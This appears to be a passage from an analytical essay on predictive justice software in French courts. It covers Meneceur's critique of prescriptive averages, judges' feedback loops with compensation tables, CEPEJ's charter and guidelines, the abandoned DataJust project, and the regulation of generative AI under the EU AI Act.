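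They had a good reason, because people with similar injuries should receive similar sums. Consistency matters most where common sense gives little guidance, as with the death of a close relative. Ronsin and Lampos note that the European Court of Human Rights also wants courts to balance predictable decisions against the need for interpretation to develop. A narrower spread of awards may therefore be an improvement.

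Whether the tool helps depends on where the spread came from. Suppose the standard deviation of €3,000 combines €2,400 from real differences between the cases and €1,800 from differences between the judges (the squares add up: 2,400² + 1,800² = 3,000²). If every judge moves halfway to the average, both figures are halved. Disagreement between judges falls to €900, but a claimant whose injury deserves €2,400 more than the average now gets only €1,200 more. The typical distance from the right award falls from €1,800 to €1,500, so the tool has helped. If the judges had differed by only €1,000 to begin with, and the cases by the same €2,400, that distance would have risen from €1,000 to €1,300. A tool that compares closely similar cases removes less of the justified variation, but it still shrinks differences based on facts missing from its data.

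The judges in the study insisted on both their independence and the need for consistency. Several spoke of the "lazy judge" who would rely too much on the tables. One recalled that around 2008 to 2010 some court presidents had opposed sharing the injury table with lawyers, because people would criticise judges who did not apply it. The courts eventually made it public so that parties could settle more easily.

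Victims who know what courts usually award can refuse low settlement offers, a benefit that a focus on judges can hide. According to one judge, insurers' offers tended to be below what courts awarded. But Licoppe and Dumoulin expect that if standard disputes settle, courts will see a larger share of complex and unusual ones. A tool that learns only from judgments would then learn from cases that no longer represent ordinary claims.

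### Evidence for the loop

Licoppe and Dumoulin's study reports that during the 2017 trial at Rennes and Douai, several judges used the software to look up their own decisions and compare themselves with the average. The company's project leader saw one judge nudge a colleague and remark that she had been right to say the colleague's awards were below average. All the judges interviewed mentioned such comparisons and how they made judges answerable for their decisions to each other and to outsiders.

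So judges looked at the average and cared how their own awards compared with it. The study did not measure whether they changed their awards, and they soon stopped using the software, so the trial was unlikely to produce a full feedback loop. One judge thought that colleagues in lower courts, who handle many kinds of dispute, would find it harder to resist such figures than specialised appeal judges. This is a plausible guess, and it suggests looking for an effect in the lower courts.

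### Fewer errors in the long run

One could defend these tools more boldly by accepting that judges follow them and arguing that this improves justice. Bex and Prakken take this defence seriously in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* They compare it to the way banks decide on loans and insurers settle claims, where relying on statistics can be reasonable even when it is unfair to a particular individual. Bex and Prakken would see no objection in principle to following an algorithm if a legal system's main aim were to minimise wrong decisions in the long run and research showed that following the algorithm achieved this.

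They doubt that either condition holds. Building an algorithm that provably reduces errors may require major technical advances, and most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case. A judge who has read the file also always has relevant information that the prediction leaves out. Bex and Prakken give the example of a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian, until one learns that his surname is Dutch.

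A tool's accuracy also would not prove that it had reduced errors. Bex and Prakken point out that if every judge obeyed the predictions, accuracy would rise to 100% whether or not the decisions were right. This is the extreme case of the loop, where *w* equals 1. Once judges have seen the predictions, agreement between predictions and judgments is no longer a fair test, and researchers need another standard of a correct decision, such as a blind review by experienced judges.

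Bex and Prakken call for experiments with real legal decision-makers. Such studies are rare now, although Dutch researchers ran several in the late 1980s and 1990s on civil servants who used software to decide benefit claims. Similar experiments could measure the performative effect. A court could give judges the same test files and show the average to a randomly chosen group of them. The difference between the two groups' awards would give an estimate of *w*. Files with unusual facts could be used to test whether judges who saw the average gave less weight to those facts.

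## Which uses he accepts, and how the critique extends to generative AI

Meneceur does not reject software in courts. The title of his September 2018 article on court computing presents digital tools as an essential lever for better and more efficient justice. A month later he wrote that he did not deny what data science could bring to the study of case law, but he opposed turning the results into formulas for prescriptive purposes ("*à des fins prescriptives*").

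### Describing and prescribing

The same program's statistics can be used to describe what courts have done or to prescribe what a judge should do. Meneceur suggests a study of divorce allowances in which researchers would compare the software's predicted amounts for couples in equivalent marital and financial situations who live in different places. If the amounts vary with location, the researchers would look for the explicit or hidden criteria behind the differences. A judge who receives only the predicted amount learns nothing about these differences and may reproduce them in the next judgment.

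Meneceur borrows an example from Pablo Jensen, a research director at the CNRS, to illustrate what large numbers can reveal. Statistics show deaths from pollution that nobody could detect in individual cases. But Jensen also warns that stable relationships are harder to find in the social sciences than in the natural ones, and he wants scientists with different outlooks to challenge the assumptions and the calculations. Meneceur sets similar conditions for designers, who should hold workshops with lawyers and social scientists, take judgments from certified sources, accept outside audits and give free access to their training data. The last condition would hurt the legaltechs' business, because a clean and well-labelled collection of judgments is a large part of what they sell.

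Meneceur objects to averages that become norms without anyone having adopted them as law. His objection does not depend on how firm the software's answer is. His 2025 study describes a program that a judge wrote for colleagues who handle consumer credit disputes, and that more than a hundred of them came to use regularly. It fills in the standard parts of a judgment, calculates the annual rate of a loan and compares it with the legal ceiling, which changes every quarter. Meneceur raises questions about the program's security, about liability and about access to the code, but not about judges' freedom. French law sets the ceiling at a third above the average rate that lenders charged in the previous quarter, so these judges do apply an average, but one that parliament has given legal force.

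### CEPEJ's graded list

CEPEJ drew a similar line in its charter two months after Meneceur's October article. Four of the charter's five principles concern fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, and transparency. The fifth, "under user control", aims to "preclude a prescriptive approach". Judges and lawyers should be able to check the decisions and data behind a result at any moment, and the result should not bind them. Litigants should know whether a tool's solution is binding and whether software has already processed their case, and they should be able to object and go before a court.

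An appendix sorts the uses of AI into four grades.

| CEPEJ's view | Uses |
|---|---|
| To encourage | Better case-law search; chatbots and document templates that help people find and use the law; projections of courts' staff and budget needs |
| Possible, with considerable precautions | Compensation scales in some civil disputes; help with settlements; online dispute resolution; locating crime |
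| To consider after more research | Anticipating court decisions; judge profiling |
| To consider with "the most extreme reservations" | Profiling individuals in criminal cases; a "quantity-based norm" |

Predictive justice falls in the third grade, so CEPEJ neither approved it nor ruled it out. That grade even includes an acceptable form of judge profiling, which gives judges detailed statistics about their own work for their use alone.

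Compensation scales and the quantity-based norm are two grades apart, although both are based on past awards. For a scale, CEPEJ wants someone to select a relevant sample of decisions, for instance through surveys, and identify the factors that determined the amounts. The quantity-based norm involves neither step. Each judge receives the content of every other judge's decisions, which is meant to bind the judge's next decision to them.

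The study appended to the charter suggests one way to put user control into practice. The software would display the words behind its estimate, with their weights, and the user could exclude a false correlation or select more relevant terms. A judge who saw that the word "adultery" had raised an allowance could remove it and look at the new figure. This would make the tool easier to question, but it would also let a judge keep removing words until the figure matched one he or she already had in mind, and that figure would not be evidence of anything.

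### DataJust

The abandoned DataJust project is a good test of the line between the uses Meneceur accepts and those he rejects, because it included both. Its founding decree gave the algorithm four purposes: to evaluate public policy on liability, to produce an "indicative" table of reference amounts for bodily injury, to inform victims and other parties so that they could settle, and to inform judges. The ministry's team worked from appeal judgments of 2017 to 2019 and planned to link the injuries in them to the sums the parties had claimed and the courts had awarded.

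An indicative table is nominally descriptive, and on CEPEJ's list it would count as a possible use that needs care. Meneceur still objected in an article of September 2020. According to Rouvière (2020), in *L'intelligence artificielle au risque du mythe*, he made three main points. He argued that people who receive a figure from a machine tend to stop checking it against their own experience. He also argued that AI does well in closed settings like Go, where the rules determine everything that can happen, and less well in open ones like law. Finally, he repeated his warning about mistaking correlations for causes. He wrote that AI was meeting "the severe shock of reality" and concluded that a moratorium on its use in the justice system would be reasonable.

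The point about checking exposes a weakness in Meneceur's distinction between descriptive and prescriptive uses. If readers defer to figures, a table won't stay descriptive just because a decree calls it "indicative", and whether a use is prescriptive depends partly on how a busy judge reads the figures. Courts could reduce the risk by having judges write down their own assessment before they see the reference amount.

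Rouvière replied that the fiercest critics were attacking projects rather than existing tools, and might be fighting a threat that wasn't real. He wrote that even a simple search engine with AI took considerable effort and never worked quite as well as its makers wanted. He was right about the state of the technique, since DataJust never got past the experimental stage. But the decree was real, and the two trial years were when criticism could still affect what judges would receive.

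Meneceur lists the restriction to appeal judgments among the reasons the ministry gave up DataJust in January 2022. In an invented example, 1,000 first-instance awards for one type of injury average €10,000, but the 100 that are appealed average €25,000 because people are more likely to contest large sums. A table built from the appeals would then show an average two and a half times that of all the awards. Adjusting for the severity of the injury would narrow the gap, but parties also appeal for reasons that no judgment records.

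This outcome supports Meneceur's doubts about the data but does not test his point about uncritical users, because judges never had a finished tool to defer to.

### From forecasts to generated text

Meneceur's book *IA générative et professionnels du droit* came out in November 2024. In a passage published in LexisNexis' *Anticipez les mutations du droit avec l'IA générative*, he proposes a principle of minimisation and proportionality for every use of AI, whether the system predicts, classifies or generates content. His reasons are the risk of bias, energy consumption and the danger of technological solutionism. He thinks a firm or a court should first ask why it would use generative AI at all, and only then identify the tasks where it adds a lot of value.

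Meneceur had already raised bias and solutionism in his 2018 articles, but energy is a new concern. The 2024 principle is also broader than the line he drew in 2018, which concerned what a judge might properly do with a statistic. It applies as well to a lawyer who wants a summary of a long contract, where no one is prescribing anything. LexisNexis, which published the book, prints the passage in a brochure that calls generative AI a revolution and ends by inviting readers to try its own assistant, Lexis+ AI.

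In 2025, Meneceur published another article in *Les Cahiers de la Justice*, which Cairn.info lists in English as "Justice and artificial intelligence: Ambitions of an approximation industry". "Approximation" fairly describes both a forecast with a margin of error and the output of a language model, which generates text based on what is probable. Lawyers and insurers also work with approximations every day, so the word is a criticism only when the error is too large for the task or nobody knows how large it is.

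In the 2025 Strasbourg study, Meneceur calls it illusory to think that a language model could "understand" justice by reading millions of published decisions. The model has only the final product, not the hearing, the exchanges between the parties or the way the case developed. It also gives too much weight to first-instance decisions, which are numerous and often thinly reasoned, and too little to the rare rulings that settle a point of law. Meneceur calls this a flattening ("*aplatissement*") of the sources. Ronsin and Lampos had similarly objected that averages ignore the hierarchy of courts.

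The first half of this argument is weaker when a judge gives the model the case file, which contains the written exchanges but not the hearing. Flattening is a more serious worry, but software designers can try to reduce it by having the search tool rank Cour de cassation rulings first. Researchers could also measure it by choosing questions on which the Cour de cassation has recently changed the rule but most published judgments still follow the old one, and counting how often a model gives the old answer.

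Meneceur also makes practical proposals for using generative AI in courts, which suggests that he does not want to exclude it. He says the state could leave the initial training of models to companies but should keep their use on case files in-house. He favours running adapted models directly on judges' own computers, even if they perform somewhat worse, because this protects confidential files better than the cloud. This drawback may be considerable, since he also warns that staff will be disappointed if the official tools perform worse than commercial ones.

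### Whether French courts have found a balance

Meneceur's tone about institutions has changed more than his view of the technique. In the 2025 study, he writes that enthusiasm for case-law statistics has calmed ("*aujourd'hui apaisé*") after great disappointments. He also concludes that the French justice system has avoided solutionism in its digital transformation and reached a balanced approach to AI. As evidence, he cites two official reports from 2025, which he describes as neither for nor against technology as such.

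One comes from the Cour de cassation (2025), whose first president and chief prosecutor set up a working group in May 2024. The court already used machine learning to remove names from decisions and to send appeals to the right civil chamber. The group studied further uses, including search by meaning instead of keywords, the detection of conflicting rulings and help with drafting. It found no form of decision aid acceptable, because judges must keep their full role and case law must be able to evolve. The court's position is close to the one Meneceur took in 2018.

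The other comes from the justice ministry. A mission led by the judge Haffide Boulakras examined sixty possible uses in three months and delivered a plan in May 2025. The plan provides for a secure assistant to help all staff search, summarise, draft and transcribe from 2025, followed by a dozen more specialised tools in 2026 and 2027. Officials had hoped seven years earlier to bring predictive tools into the courts, but the plan leaves predictive justice aside as a hackneyed question that the ministry should take up only to demonstrate its limits and fight any harmful effects.

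Both reports, though, describe what the institutions that wrote them intend to do. According to Meneceur's study, court staff are also increasingly using commercial generative tools unofficially, because they want help with their workload and often find the official software obsolete. "Balanced" is therefore a fair description of the policy, but it is less informative about how judges use chatbots in practice.

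The research that Meneceur supports also needs data, and the policy on releasing it is becoming more restrictive. The full release of court decisions is several years late, and criminal decisions will probably not appear before 2027 or 2028. In July 2025 a working group under Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of the Cour de cassation, proposed removing the names of all judges and clerks by default. Fuller data would go only to certain users, possibly for a fee. This would make profiling harder, but researchers would need permission to do the descriptive work that Meneceur wants.

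### The case for larger benefits

Gérald Darmanin, the justice minister who received the Boulakras plan, called AI's opportunities for judges, staff and the public "immense". *Réflexions de l'AIAB sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans les systèmes judiciaires* (2025), written by CEPEJ's advisers on AI, covers potential benefits immediately after the introduction, beginning with those for litigants.

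In a December 2024 report, the French Sénat's rapporteurs gave a more pointed reason for courts to move faster. They found a growing technological gap between the courts, which had long underinvested in computing, and the regulated legal professions, which were already adopting generative AI and writing codes of good practice for it. They also warned that unequal access to the tools among lawyers could make the parties unequal before the judge. These are good arguments against minimisation as a general rule. If lawyers can use AI to produce more and longer filings, a court without it falls further behind, and delay is also an injustice. Yet the same report describes broad agreement on keeping the legal limits on predictive justice, so one can want more AI in courts without wanting it to forecast judgments.

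The most concrete benefit in Meneceur's study comes from much simpler software, a service called Mon Suivi Justice that texts people reminders of their appointments with the justice system. The rate of missed appointments fell by 30%. The trial also showed that the original summonses were unclear, so the team could correct them. The study has no comparable figure for generative AI in French courts.

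### Current rules and evaluation

CEPEJ adopted its *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* in December 2025, seven years after the charter. By June 2026 it had listed 176 digital tools for justice, most of them European, including 51 added in 2025. It reported that courts and lawyers were increasingly using language models for research and drafting, whereas early projects had mainly digitised procedures. The list includes many kinds of tools and does not measure how much they are used, but research and drafting are very different from the forecasts that legaltech companies promoted in 2016.

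Meneceur has also come to put more weight on binding law. In 2018 he defended non-binding principles as a useful laboratory for later legislation. In the title of a May 2021 article listed on his CV, he wrote that trust will come from international regulation, and in his 2025 study he noted that the CEPEJ charter creates no obligations for anyone who designs or uses AI.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk the systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Their makers will have to document them and show that they comply before putting them on the market. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The judicial category covers tools for courts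 and for similar work in out-of-court dispute resolution. It generally excludes programs that insurers use privately to value their claims, although insurers were among the first customers of legal-tech companies.

Hyde and colleagues studied that wider market in their February 2025 report on how to regulate forecasting tools. Two of them work at the LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. They concluded that legal professionals need training, and that a method must still be developed to determine which decisions on the merits should count most. Without that method, testers can check whether a tool's forecasts match later judgments, a check Meneceur called for in 2018, but they have no agreed way to judge whether the tool gives a sound picture of the law.
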